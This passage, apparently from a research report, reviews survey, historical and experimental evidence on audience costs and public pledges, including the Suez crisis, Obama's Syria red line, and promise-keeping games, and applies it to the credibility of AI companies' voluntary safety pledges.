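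Takei also asked whether respondents supported the change of policy, would want to work with the government concerned, trusted that government, and trusted its citizens. The answers changed little. Only three of the eight results (four questions for each country) showed a significant fall, and willingness to cooperate did not fall significantly for either country. China did no worse than Japan on these questions. Breaking a promise of restraint seems to make people more sceptical but not much less willing to cooperate.

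There is less evidence on approval. Besides the 2015 survey and its failed replication, Takei cites a 2017 experiment by Quek in which citizens punished a leader for breaking a commitment to peace. Two positive results and one negative establish little about the size of the penalty, but they suggest it is less dependable than the penalty for an empty threat.

### Excuses that work

Levendusky and Horowitz tested how people respond when a president gives a reason for backing down. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), 39 per cent of respondents who read about a president who made a threat and then backed down after receiving new information approved of him, compared with 33 per cent of those who read about a president who never got involved. The difference was too small to rule out chance, but the experiment found no sign of a penalty for backing down.

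Levy and colleagues tested the same excuse for both kinds of retreat. Some respondents read that new information showed that the original policy was against American interests, and that military experts agreed with the change. The excuse raised approval of a president who backed out of a threat from 29 to 65 per cent, which was 14 points higher than approval of a president who had made no threat and stayed out.

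For backing in, the excuse raised approval by a smaller amount, 10 points, to 51 per cent, but the initial penalty had also been smaller. Approval was statistically indistinguishable from the 53 per cent for a president who threatened to intervene and did so, and identical to that for a president who promised to stay out and did. In this survey, then, a president with an acceptable reason lost no approval by breaking a promise to stay out.

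Some respondents may have assumed a justification of their own. Those who read no justification were 8 percentage points more likely to think the president had acted on new information after a broken pledge to stay out of a war than after an abandoned threat to enter one. Levy and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain why respondents penalized the president less for breaking the pledge. Most readers would presumably think that a leader who had wanted to stay out had some reason for changing course.

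The excuse combined new intelligence with expert agreement, so a follow-up survey tested them separately. Each reduced the penalty on its own, and the intelligence worked slightly better. An AI company could offer both by announcing that new tests had shown a capability threshold to be too strict and that outside specialists supported changing it.

In the survey, however, the story presented it as fact that the information existed and that the experts agreed, and nobody in the story disputed this. A real company would be reporting on its own tests, and a rival or former employee might quickly contradict it. The surveys probably show close to the most that an excuse can achieve, and even then the excuse did only a little to restore belief in the president's future promises.

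Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Backing Up, Not Backing Down*, found that a leader who abandons a threat can also reduce the penalty by substituting a different policy. The commitment is still broken, but the leader can point to an effort to reach the same goal. A developer would do this if it promised one safeguard, found it unready, and released the model with heavier monitoring instead. Whether people would accept the substitute might depend on how well they understood what each safeguard does, and most of the public doesn't understand this very well.

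Agreement with the new policy can matter more than any excuse. *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin, 2014) tested reactions to trade policies that broke an international agreement. People who already had strong views on trade, for or against, reacted little to the violation, while those without strong views objected to it. If the same holds for AI, the people most committed to slowing development would condemn an early release, and enthusiasts would welcome it, whether or not the company had promised to wait. The promise would matter most to people with no firm opinion, who are also unlikely to be following the issue closely.

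### From the survey to a real retreat

The basic effect also appears outside the United States. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* reports an early 2023 replication of Kertzer and Brutger's experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. Across 14,183 respondents, a leader who made a threat and backed down scored 0.66 points lower on a seven-point approval scale than one who stayed out, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The penalty was statistically significant in all seven countries and ranged from 0.29 points in India to 0.91 in Germany.

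The effect was also only about half as large in the new American sample, at 0.64 points, as in the original American comparison, which found 1.36 points with 451 respondents. Small first studies often overstate an effect, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. The belligerence cost varied more between countries, and even its direction differed. Studies from one country can therefore show fairly reliably that people dislike a bluff, but not whether they would have preferred the leader to say nothing.

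All these surveys make people pay attention to both the threat and the retreat, which appear a few sentences apart. The seven-country replication also admitted only respondents who had passed attention checks. Outside a survey, months may separate the two events, and many people will have heard of only one or neither. Suppose a leader who breaks a promise loses 12 points among people who know about it, but only a quarter of voters know. The average loss across all voters is 3 points, which could easily be lost in the ordinary movement of opinion polls.

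Survey respondents who disapprove of a leader for backing down might still vote for that leader. They can mark down an imaginary president without having to weigh the broken threat against taxes, party loyalty or the alternative candidate. Samples can also be unrepresentative. Levy and colleagues recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 86 per cent of their respondents were under 44, compared with 44 per cent of American adults. Their results were similar across subgroups, however, so the youth of the sample is probably not a serious problem.

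For the theory to work, leaders must also expect the penalty. In the summer of 2006, Tomz and three Stanford students interviewed 75 members of the British House of Commons, 47 of whom took part in a version of the experiment. Of those who read about a prime minister making an empty threat, 59 per cent expected most British voters to disapprove, compared with 15 per cent of those who read about one staying out. Because so few politicians took part, the 95 per cent interval for the 44-point difference runs from 19 to 66, but even the lower end is substantial. In the American survey, slightly less than half the public had disapproved of the bluff. British and American voters may differ, but if politicians do overestimate the reaction, their mistake would restrain them as much as a real penalty.

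The members of parliament were less sure that backing down is riskier for a democrat than for a dictator. Asked which leader was more likely to lose power after doing so, 46 per cent chose the democrat, 32 per cent chose the dictator, and 22 per cent saw no difference. Some pointed out that a dictator has nobody to share the blame with and depends on looking strong. That reasoning might also apply to a company whose founder makes its promises in person.

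A leader who fears the public's reaction to backing down may still fail to convince an opponent of that fear. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, note that most experiments question citizens of the country that makes the threat, although the opponent has to believe that the public would punish the leader for backing down. An AI developer deciding whether to match a competitor's pledge would face the same difficulty, since it would need to know what the competitor would lose by breaking the pledge.

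None of these experiments involves a company backing down. Approval matters to presidents because voters can remove them, whereas a company's audience is made up of customers, employees, investors and officials, who each respond in different ways. An experiment on AI developers would therefore need to measure whether customers would change supplier, engineers would turn down a job, or legislators would still accept a voluntary pledge in place of a law. Levy and colleagues found a modest loss of approval but a large loss of trust, so how much a company appears to lose by backing down could depend on which of the two researchers ask about.

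## What crisis records and archives show

Real leaders, unlike the hypothetical presidents in surveys, can avoid backing down when the penalty would be heavy. *Looking for Audience Costs* (Schultz 2001) explains how this selection distorts the historical record.

A hypothetical example illustrates the distortion. Suppose 50 democratic and 50 autocratic leaders have each made a threat they would now like to drop. If they backed down, 40 of the democrats would lose 30 points of support and the other ten would lose 5. Among the autocrats, ten would lose 30 points and 40 would lose 5. The average penalty is therefore 25 points for democrats, 10 for autocrats and 17.5 overall. Suppose also that one in ten of the leaders facing the large loss backs down anyway, along with eight in ten of those facing the small one. A historian who studies these 45 retreats will find an average penalty of about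 8 points, less than half the true figure. The average will be about 13 points among the democrats who backed down and 6 among the autocrats, so the gap between the two groups will appear to be about half its true size.

Schultz found both distortions using a formal model and computer simulations. The distortions weaken the most obvious test of the theory, which is to check whether leaders who back down lose office. In one such test in 2000, Christopher Gelpi and Joseph Grieco found no extra punishment for democratic leaders, but we might see the same result if the leaders with the most to lose had avoided backing down.

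Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, think theorists can take this defence too far. A threat binds a leader only if the leader runs some risk of punishment, and historians can study what happened to leaders who were caught bluffing. The selection problem explains how small observed penalties could coexist with large hidden ones, but it gives no reason to believe that the hidden ones are large.

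### Whether democracies' threats work better

One way around the problem is to study the leader's opponent. If democratic leaders face higher audience costs, as Fearon suggested, other states should take their threats more seriously. Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, tested this on militarised disputes from 1816 to 1980 by looking at whether the target of a challenge responded with military action of its own. Two theories of democracy predict opposite responses. If elections mainly make war risky for politicians, targets should doubt a democracy's threats and resist them more often. If democracy mainly helps a government show that it is serious, they should resist less often.

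Targets were less likely to respond militarily to a democratic challenger than to a non-democratic one, and the difference was about as large as that between a major-power and a minor-power challenger. After a partial test, Schultz tentatively rejected the explanation that democracies had simply picked targets that were unlikely to fight back.

Explanations other than audience costs could also account for the result, however. Schultz had argued elsewhere that opposition parties do much to make democratic threats credible. They confirm that the country is behind a threat by supporting it, and expose a bluff by attacking it. This can happen even if voters don't care about broken promises. Democracies also have few territorial disputes, which are especially likely to lead to war, so some of their success may come from bargaining over easier issues.

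Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged the underlying data in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). Snyder and Borghard, citing an earlier version, report that Downes and Sechser found no relevant threat by a leader in a large proportion of the cases in the standard databases. A clash between border patrols can count as a dispute, for example, but if the other side does nothing in response, that tells us little about whether it would have believed an ultimatum. When Downes and Sechser recoded the data to focus on real threats and whether those threats worked, they found no clear advantage for democracies.

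Using autocracies as the comparison group is also a problem. Citing the political scientist Jessica Weeks, Gartzke and Lupu point out in *Still Looking for Audience Costs* that autocrats may be able to create audience costs too. To do so, they need a domestic group that can coordinate against the leader and has a reason to. That group must think that threatening and backing down is worse than conceding at the start, and foreign governments must be able to see that the leader is vulnerable.

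The Soviet Union met the first condition under Nikita Khrushchev but not under Stalin. Stalin controlled the secret police and could have disloyal officials killed. Khrushchev did not control the KGB, so his colleagues could plot against him without his knowledge, and they removed him in 1964. Most of them kept their jobs afterwards, which made the plot less risky. The third condition also held, since Western newspapers had been reporting on Khrushchev's political troubles for years.

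Treating all autocracies as one group hides these differences. Breaking down the dispute records by type of autocracy shows that democracies are no better at signalling resolve than most autocracies. They do better only than states where one person dominates the elite, certain monarchies, and unstable regimes whose politics outsiders cannot read. Outsiders also have difficulty reading the politics of new democracies. A leader's risk of punishment therefore depends less on elections than on whether somebody can organise the punishment.

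### Estimating penalties that nobody paid

Researchers can also infer the penalty for giving way from how countries behave throughout their disputes, including when they stand firm. If a country hardly ever gives way first, even when peace would be valuable to it, giving way probably carries a heavy penalty. In *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, Kurizaki and Whang (2015) used a statistical model of this kind to estimate both the audience costs that leaders incurred and those they avoided. They found audience costs in various types of regime, with larger ones for democratic leaders. But they assumed that a country's audience cost varied linearly with its score on a democracy scale, so their model could not reveal differences between countries with the same score.

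In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) dropped that assumption and estimated a separate audience cost for each of 125 countries. In their model, two countries decide each month whether to act peacefully, make a threat or attack. A threat by either side puts them in a crisis the following month, and an attack puts them at war. A country incurs an audience cost if it de-escalates while its opponent holds firm or escalates further, though it may accept that cost if it expects lasting peace in return. The researchers estimated the costs by finding the values that made the model best fit the monthly record of real disputes from 1993 to 2007.

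They used the fitted model to predict what would happen if a country's audience cost rose, counting each pair of countries twice, once from each side. In 78 per cent of cases the country stood firm more often, and in 75 per cent its opponent backed down more often. The country also started more disputes in 81 per cent of cases, because it could expect to do better in them, but other countries became more reluctant to challenge it. When both countries' costs rose by the same amount, peace became more likely in 80 per cent of pairs.

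Democracies had higher audience costs on average in these estimates, and a free press could raise them strongly, as Slantchev's model of the media had predicted. A long-standing rival lowered them. Democracies with rivals had roughly the same costs as autocracies with legal rules for removing the leader, such as China. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters may give a leader more leeway when the opponent is a rival.

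These estimates are the best evidence from dispute records that countries lose a lot by backing down, but they measure more than the penalty for breaking a commitment. In the model, the audience cost is whatever a country loses by backing down first, whether or not its leader had promised anything, and Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco take no position on where that cost comes from. A public that wanted war from the start would raise the estimate just as much as one that hated empty threats. Telling the two apart requires looking at what people said and wrote during the crises.

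### What leaders said and what publics punished

Snyder and Borghard looked at cases since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state, and chose those that seemed most favourable to audience cost theory. The ideal evidence would have been a public that opposed military action before its leader threatened it, then punished the leader for not following through. They found no clear case of this.

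They also found that leaders rarely commit themselves in the way the theory requires. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, found no threats that created a commitment where none existed before. Leaders usually warned of unspecified "grave consequences" and left the trigger, timing and response open. A vague threat lets a leader learn how determined the opponent is without having to fight if the opponent stands firm. The leader can also more easily make excuses, such as that the opponent did something slightly different from what the threat covered, or that a boycott was the intended response all along. Baum (2004), in *Going Private*, argues that American presidents often keep a crisis out of the public eye when the strategic stakes are modest.

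Snyder and Borghard found their clearest ultimatum in the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the canal, Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt. After the invasion, Britain and France gave both sides 12 hours to withdraw from the canal and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Nasser refused. British and French forces bombed Egyptian airfields and landed at the northern end of the canal, but stopped within days when the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

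In September, 49 per cent of British respondents had disapproved of giving Egypt such an ultimatum and 34 per cent had approved. After the ceasefire, 53 per cent agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation. By December, 53 per cent thought it had been right to accept the ceasefire, while 34 per cent thought the operation should have continued. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of his health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. Critics attacked him for using force and for lying to Parliament about the arrangement with Israel. The few who objected to the withdrawal had been hawks before the ultimatum.

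Suez is an imperfect test because Eden did send troops and stopped under heavy pressure from an ally. Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain thought the operation had carried out the threat, and that under the theory a failed use of force should increase the penalty. Even so, voters could reasonably have distinguished a bluff from an attack that the Americans had stopped.

President Jimmy Carter did suffer politically in the Iran hostage crisis. His approval rose from 32 to 61 per cent in the weeks after Iranian students seized the American embassy in November 1979, when most Americans opposed a military response. By January 1980, 58 per cent thought he should have taken stronger action. He did not threaten force to free the hostages until April, and after a failed rescue attempt he did not carry out the threat. He lost that year's election to the more hawkish Ronald Reagan. Because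 the public had turned against Carter before he made the threat, Snyder and Borghard attribute the punishment to a policy that looked weak and incompetent, rather than to his failure to follow through.

### Trachtenberg's crises and the replies

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). According to the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, he chose crises between great powers that ended without war and involved at least one democracy. His dozen or so cases run from a war scare in 1875 to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He argued that for the theory to hold, the opponent must have understood that the democratic leader would find it hard to back down for fear of punishment at home, and he found little sign of this. In the Eastern Crisis of 1877–78, for example, he argued that Britain's prime minister, Benjamin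 Disraeli, had made no precise commitment that anyone could blame him for breaking, and was willing to fight Russia anyway if the terms were bad.

Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, divides Trachtenberg's case against audience cost theory into three claims: leaders avoid creating audience costs, opponents ignore the costs leaders do create, and other factors explain how crises end. Slantchev accepts the third claim for many crises. But he thinks the first supports the theory, because leaders would have no reason to avoid public commitments that did not bind them. The first claim is also hard to reconcile with the second, because if public commitments do bind leaders, it would be very surprising if opponents never noticed.

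Snyder and Borghard offer a way to reconcile the two claims. Psychologists have found that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to attribute its behaviour to character instead of circumstances. A dictator could therefore miss a constraint that the democratic leader feels. If that happens often, a leader who makes a public threat loses the freedom to back down and gains little credibility in return.

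Slantchev reads some of Trachtenberg's cases differently. In 1911 the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling to strengthen his position in a dispute with France over Morocco. When Germany settled for less than the public expected, the government suffered serious political damage. This is close to what the theory predicts, and it happened in a country that was not a democracy. In 1898 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published diplomatic papers about a confrontation with France at Fashoda, in Sudan. Trachtenberg thinks Salisbury hoped to calm public opinion, but the publication set off so many angry speeches that even small concessions became impossible. Snyder and Borghard argue that the British public was furious with France before Salisbury published anything, so it hardly needed a commitment to make it oppose concessions. Slantchev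 doubts that Fashoda supports the original theory, because he thinks British military moves, not public statements, made the French give way.

Slantchev adds the 1962 war between China and India, which Trachtenberg left out. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had kept his border negotiations with China secret for years until the opposition forced him to publish the correspondence. The outcry was so strong that his government refused all concessions and began moving troops forward. China, which seems to have fully understood the commitment, concluded that Nehru would not compromise and attacked.

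Gartzke and Lupu question whether archives could settle the matter. A leader who plans to provoke the public so that he can't back down has good reason not to write the plan down, since citizens who learned of it might refuse to go along. Other leaders may sense that a public statement will be hard to take back without spelling it out. The absence of such plans from the files is weak evidence against audience costs. A lack of discussion in the opponent's files is probably stronger evidence, because an opponent trying to judge whether a threat was real had every reason to discuss the threatener's domestic politics in private. Trachtenberg did find one such discussion, from before the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned that putting missiles in Cuba would create political trouble for President Kennedy at home, but Khrushchev took little interest.

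### Obama's red line in Syria

In the best-known recent case, President Barack Obama was answering a reporter's question on 20 August 2012 when he said a red line for the United States would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" in Syria's civil war, and that this would change his calculus. He did not specify a quantity of weapons, and he did not promise to use force. Snyder and Borghard found that hedged warnings like this were typical.

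The hedges worked at first, when the White House announced in June 2013 that Syria's government had used chemical weapons on a small scale and responded with more support for the rebels. But journalists and politicians had been repeating the words "red line" for months without the hedges. On 21 August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and was clearly large enough to cross the red line. The American government put the number of dead at 1,429.

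The administration prepared to strike. Secretary of State John Kerry argued that American credibility was at stake, and that other countries were watching to see whether the United States meant what it said. Then the British Parliament voted against taking part, and on 31 August Obama announced that he had decided on military action but would ask Congress to approve it first. A few days later he told reporters that the world, rather than he, had set the red line when governments agreed to ban chemical weapons. His request to Congress and his statement to reporters spread responsibility for both the commitment and the decision to act on it.

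Congress never held a full vote on the strike, and the House of Representatives looked likely to reject it. On 9 September Kerry remarked that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid a strike by handing over all his chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea, and within a week Russia and the United States had agreed on a plan. Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons, and by June 2014 about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country. The deal removed more of the arsenal than a limited strike could have destroyed, but Syria kept some ability to use such weapons. Another sarin attack killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

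Opinion polls show how hard it would have been to predict the public's reaction. In April 2013 the Pew Research Center found that Americans favoured military action by 45 to 31 per cent if it was confirmed that Syria had used chemical weapons. When a strike became a real prospect at the end of August, 48 per cent opposed it and 29 per cent favoured it. Obama's later decision to postpone the strike and pursue the Russian plan had the approval of 67 per cent, while 23 per cent disapproved. His overall approval in Gallup's polls stayed in the mid-forties.

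Sceptics see the same pattern here as in Suez. The public disliked the policy that the red line implied and was glad to see the president drop it. Many of his loudest critics, such as Senator John McCain, had wanted the United States to intervene long before Ghouta. Obama later told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that he was proud of the decision, and that proving one's willingness to bomb a country was a terrible reason to use force.

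Supporters of the theory can point to the three weeks before the deal. Obama asked Congress to authorise a strike that he had been reluctant to make and that most voters did not want, which is easier to explain if his own words had made doing nothing politically damaging. The threat may also have persuaded Russia and Syria to offer to give up Syria's chemical weapons. Leon Panetta, Obama's defence secretary until early 2013, argued that the failure to strike had damaged American credibility. But the chemical attack itself would have put pressure on any president, and we can't know what Obama would have done if he had never mentioned a red line.

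The polls also cannot show that his words carried no penalty. By the time he backed away, he had the Russian plan to offer instead and knew that most Americans opposed a strike. A president with an angry, hawkish public and no such plan might well have ordered the strike, and the case would then have been recorded as a threat carried out.

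## Experiments on people who pledge in public

President Obama may have asked Congress to authorize a strike on Syria because he feared what others would say if he did nothing, or because he disliked going back on his own words. In a crisis, both motives encourage a leader to keep a commitment, so historians can seldom separate them. Experimenters can try to do so by having people commit themselves where nobody could punish them for changing their minds. If people still hold to what they said, the cause is consistency pressure rather than an audience cost.

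### Judgements on paper

Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), asked students in New York to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, an easy task. On 24 trials, two-thirds of the total, everyone else gave the same wrong answer. In the face-to-face version, the others were accomplices in the same room. In the anonymous version, the students sat behind partitions and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel.

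Some students wrote down their own answer before they saw anyone else's, and the experimenters varied what happened to the note.

| What the student did first | Average errors, anonymous | Average errors, face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Wrote on a pad and wiped it clean after each trial | 3.90 | not tested |
| Wrote on unsigned paper and later threw it away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
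| Signed the paper and handed it in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

In the anonymous version, writing a note on unsigned paper cut errors by about three quarters. Signing the paper and handing it in made no further difference. In the face-to-face version, students who signed made more errors than those who didn't, a statistically significant difference and the opposite of what Deutsch and Gerard had predicted. At first sight, then, the reduction in errors came entirely from the commitment itself, not from making it public.

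Students who used the erasable pad knew that nobody else would ever see what they had written, and their errors fell by only about a third. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that the students with ordinary paper felt as though others could read it, even though they had been told to throw it away. If that is right, a little under half of their improvement came from making a commitment and the rest from the feeling that somebody might see it. But students with ordinary paper could also look back at what they had written, while those with the erasable pad could not. With 11 to 13 students in each group, the experiment is too small to show which difference mattered.

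Deutsch and Gerard suggest that someone who has given in once finds it easier to give in again. Students who began with a harder series, judging the lines from memory, made more errors over the whole experiment than those who began with the lines in view (5.71 compared with 4.12). A first small retreat from a pledge might likewise make the next one easier, although these students were only standing by a judgement about a line, and giving in caused them no more than some embarrassment.

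### The wish to be consistent

Robert Cialdini's book *Influence* (1984) turned findings like these into a general principle. Cialdini argued that people who have taken a stand feel pressure to behave in line with it, and that the pressure is strongest if they took the stand actively, in public, with some effort and of their own free will. *When Intentions Go Public* (2009), by Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues, summarises the supposed mechanism, in which a public statement commits speakers to a picture of themselves, such as "I am a productive person", and they then act to match it. The paper also mentions a separate process, accountability, which is the expectation of having to explain oneself.

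The theory behind the principle is Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. Dissonance is the discomfort of holding two thoughts that don't fit together, like "I said I would wait" and "I am not waiting". People want to end the discomfort, and they can do so by waiting after all, or by deciding that the promise was never important or that somebody else was responsible for breaking it. The theory therefore predicts that people will either keep their promises or find a way to feel better about breaking them. Lincoln's new understanding of the word "invasion" could be an example of the latter.

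Most tests of the theory have asked people to argue for something they oppose, a method called induced compliance. In the best-known early version, from 1959, students told somebody that a dull task had been interesting. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20, presumably because $1 was too little to excuse the lie. Later researchers varied how free students felt to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. Under the theory, students who felt free to refuse would have no excuse for what they had written, so they would change their opinions to match it.

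*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of this idea so far. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 participants, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them. Two groups wrote arguments for an unpopular policy, in most places higher tuition fees. The experimenter simply told one of these groups to begin, but told the other that taking part was completely voluntary and had them sign a form saying so. A third group got the same reminder but wrote about something unrelated.

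The reminder made students feel freer to refuse (6.5 compared with 4.4 on a nine-point scale), but it had no effect on their opinions. Support for the policy averaged 2.60 among students told that writing was voluntary and 2.66 among the others, a difference of −0.03 standard deviations (95 per cent interval −0.10 to 0.04). The 1983 experiment that served as the model found an effect of 2.40 standard deviations, with ten students in each group.

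Writing the arguments did change minds a little. Support was 2.14 in the third group, which was 0.26 standard deviations lower than among the students who had freely argued for the policy. Dissonance could explain this, but students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. Those who wrote against their own view did feel more conflicted, as Festinger would expect. Yet within that group, the more conflicted students ended up less favourable to the policy, which is the wrong way round if people change their minds to relieve the conflict. (Students with strong opinions may both feel more conflict and move less.)

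Critics objected that even the students given a plain instruction felt fairly free, so the comparison was too weak to reveal the effect. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that nine earlier studies reported the classic effect although their low-choice groups felt freer still. They also list about a hundred earlier experiments of this type, most with fewer than 25 people in each group and none with a plan registered in advance. They think this kind of experiment is unreliable, but they don't claim to have refuted dissonance theory, because other kinds of experiment support it.

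For pledges, the failed replication mainly undermines the idea that people become more attached to a statement because they made it freely. Companies' safety pledges are mostly voluntary, but we can't assume that this makes executives believe in them more. The replication is much less informative about whether people keep promises, because it measured students' opinions right after a five-minute writing task and none of them had promised to do anything.

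### The promise and the expectation

Economists have studied promise-keeping more directly, with money at stake. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had pairs of strangers play a game once. Player A can take a safe option that gives both players $5, or trust player B, who can then either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or cooperate. If B cooperates, B gets $10 and A has a five-in-six chance of $12 but otherwise gets nothing. When A gets nothing, A therefore can't be sure whether B cheated. In some sessions, B could first send A a written message.

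Promises greatly increased cooperation, even though a B who cared only about money would cheat whatever the message said, and A would foresee this and take the $5. Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt aversion, a dislike of giving others less than they expect. If A is certain that B will cooperate, A expects $10 on average, so a B who cheats lets A down by $10, compared with $5 if A thinks B is only 50 per cent likely to cooperate.

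Suppose each dollar of A's disappointment feels to B like losing 50 cents. Cheating earns B an extra $4, so B will cooperate only if A expects more than $8, and for that A must be more than 80 per cent sure of B. Without a message, A might be 60 per cent sure, and B would cheat. If a promise raises A's confidence to 90 per cent, and B knows it, B will prefer to keep the promise. On this account, a promise binds only by raising expectations, so a promise that nobody believed would not bind anyone.

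B might also dislike breaking a promise, whatever A expects. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, found a way to tell the two motives apart. In his version, 192 students in Jena exchanged messages in pairs before chance decided which of the two would choose how to divide the money. Most promised to cooperate if the choice fell to them. Vanberg then gave half of the choosers a new partner. The choosers knew about the switch and could read the messages the new partner had received, but the partners did not know whether a switch had happened. A switched chooser therefore often faced someone whose high expectations rested on another person's promise.

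In Vanberg's experiment, people who had made a promise cooperated 73 per cent of the time with the person they had made it to. They cooperated 54 per cent of the time with a new partner who had received a similar promise from somebody else, about as often as people who had promised nothing. They thought both kinds of partner expected nearly the same of them, so expectations can't explain the gap. Vanberg concludes that people prefer to keep their own word.

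The conclusion may not extend to one-sided promises. Students in Rome played the original trust game, in which only B sends a message. Those who had made a promise cooperated 74 per cent of the time with their own partner, 70 per cent of the time with a new partner who had received a promise from someone else, and 59 per cent of the time with a new partner who had received no promise. They seem to have responded to what the other person expected, regardless of who had raised the expectation. In Vanberg's game both sides had usually made promises, so breaking one may have felt more like breaking an agreement.

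A company's public pledge is usually one-sided, which makes it more like the game in Rome. If guilt depends on expectations, a company can make its own pledge less binding by hedging it, because the public will then expect less.

Neither explanation depends on anyone watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the 2006 experiment under a double-blind procedure, designed to keep participants from worrying about what the experimenters might think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. At least in these games, many people keep a promise even when they have no reputation to protect.

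The form of the promise made a large difference, however. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg 2008), players could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and they behaved much as they did when no messages were possible. The free-form messages had been much more effective. This is discouraging for declarations that many signatories adopt in the same words, although a brief game between strangers is very different from an international summit.

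### When a commitment has the opposite effect

Gollwitzer and colleagues doubted that an audience always strengthens an intention. Someone who wants to be a good lawyer can feel partly like one just by telling others about plans to study law, and may then feel less need to study. In their first experiment, 49 psychology students in Germany wrote down two study intentions for the coming week. The experimenter read the intentions of half the students and told the rest that the page had been included in the questionnaire by mistake and would be thrown away. A week later, students whose intentions had gone unread reported acting on them on 2.7 days, compared with 1.9 days for students whose intentions had been read.

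That result relied on the students' own reports, but the next two experiments measured behaviour. Law students who had said they would make the most of every chance to learn spent 46 minutes on practice cases if nobody had looked at their answer, and 42 minutes if the experimenter had. Students strongly committed to becoming clinical psychologists, who had said they intended to watch recordings of therapy, watched one for 39 minutes if their intention had gone unnoticed, and 28 minutes if the experimenter had noticed it. Students with a weaker commitment showed no such difference. In a fourth experiment, law students who told a group about their intentions felt more like lawyers afterwards.

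The size of the effect is uncertain because the samples were very small (the comparison of 39 and 28 minutes rests on 13 people). The audience also did nothing except take notice. No student had promised the experimenter anything, and the experimenter had no reason to mind if a student did less. The experiments are therefore a warning about publicity without accountability, especially announcements that flatter the speaker. "We are a responsible company" carries more of this risk than "we will not release the model before an outside laboratory has tested it".

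Commitment can also hold people to a course they ought to abandon. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students played a company executive with money to spend on research. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million, while others learned that a different executive had already chosen. All then saw how the chosen division had performed and divided a further $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million, compared with an average of around $9 million in the other groups.

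Staw varied personal responsibility, not publicity, so the experiment doesn't show that an audience makes people more reluctant to abandon a mistake, though a public record of the choice is unlikely to make the mistake easier to admit. The experiment also suggests that consistency could work against a safety pledge, because an executive who has promised caution may have committed far more, over many more years, to the product's success.

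### Pledges outside the laboratory

Most field trials compare people who pledged with people who did not, so they can show that pledging works but not whether making the pledge public adds anything. To test the effect of publicity, researchers need to compare people who make a pledge in private with people who make the same pledge in public.

Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment and Behavior Change*, pooled experiments that asked people to commit to environmentally friendly behaviour. The commitments changed behaviour in the short and long term, especially compared with control groups. But Lokhorst and colleagues describe the results as mixed, and say researchers need to better understand why commitment works when it does.

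Weight-loss trials show how hard it is to isolate the effect of a pledge. Coupe, Peters and colleagues, in *The effect of commitment-making on weight loss and behaviour change in adults* (2019), found ten trials of commitments with no money attached, but could pool only three, with 409 participants. People who signed a contract lost 1.5 kg more within six months than people who did not (95 per cent interval 0.7 to 2.4). In two of these trials the difference after a year was 1.7 kg, but the interval extended to zero. The contract always came as part of a weight-loss programme, while the comparison group got little or no help. The 1.5 kg is therefore the effect of the programme and contract together, and the contract may have contributed much or nothing.

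Only two of the ten trials compared the same programme with and without a commitment. One found no significant difference. In the other, women in India publicly committed to a weight-loss goal, and at six months they did about 8 percentage points better against their goals than women who made no public commitment. Women whose commitments stayed public for sixteen weeks also did about 8 points better than those whose commitments stayed public for three. Since both groups had made the same kind of commitment, that difference is evidence about the effect of publicity itself. However, the researchers excluded women who would not agree to go public, and Coupe and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias on several counts.

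In 2014 Daniella Meeker and colleagues published a trial of public pledges about antibiotics with 14 clinicians in Los Angeles. Half of them put up large posters in their examination rooms, with their photograph and signature, promising not to prescribe antibiotics that would do more harm than good. Over the following 12 weeks, inappropriate prescribing for respiratory infections fell from about 43 to 34 per cent among these clinicians, while it rose from about 44 to 53 per cent among the others. After statistical adjustment, the posters made a difference of nearly 20 percentage points.

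The posters committed the doctor in front of every patient, but they also gave patients reasons why antibiotics might not help, reminded the doctor of the guidelines at each visit, and gave the doctor something to point to when a patient insisted. No group of clinicians signed the same letter and kept it private, so we don't know how much of the effect came from making the pledge public.

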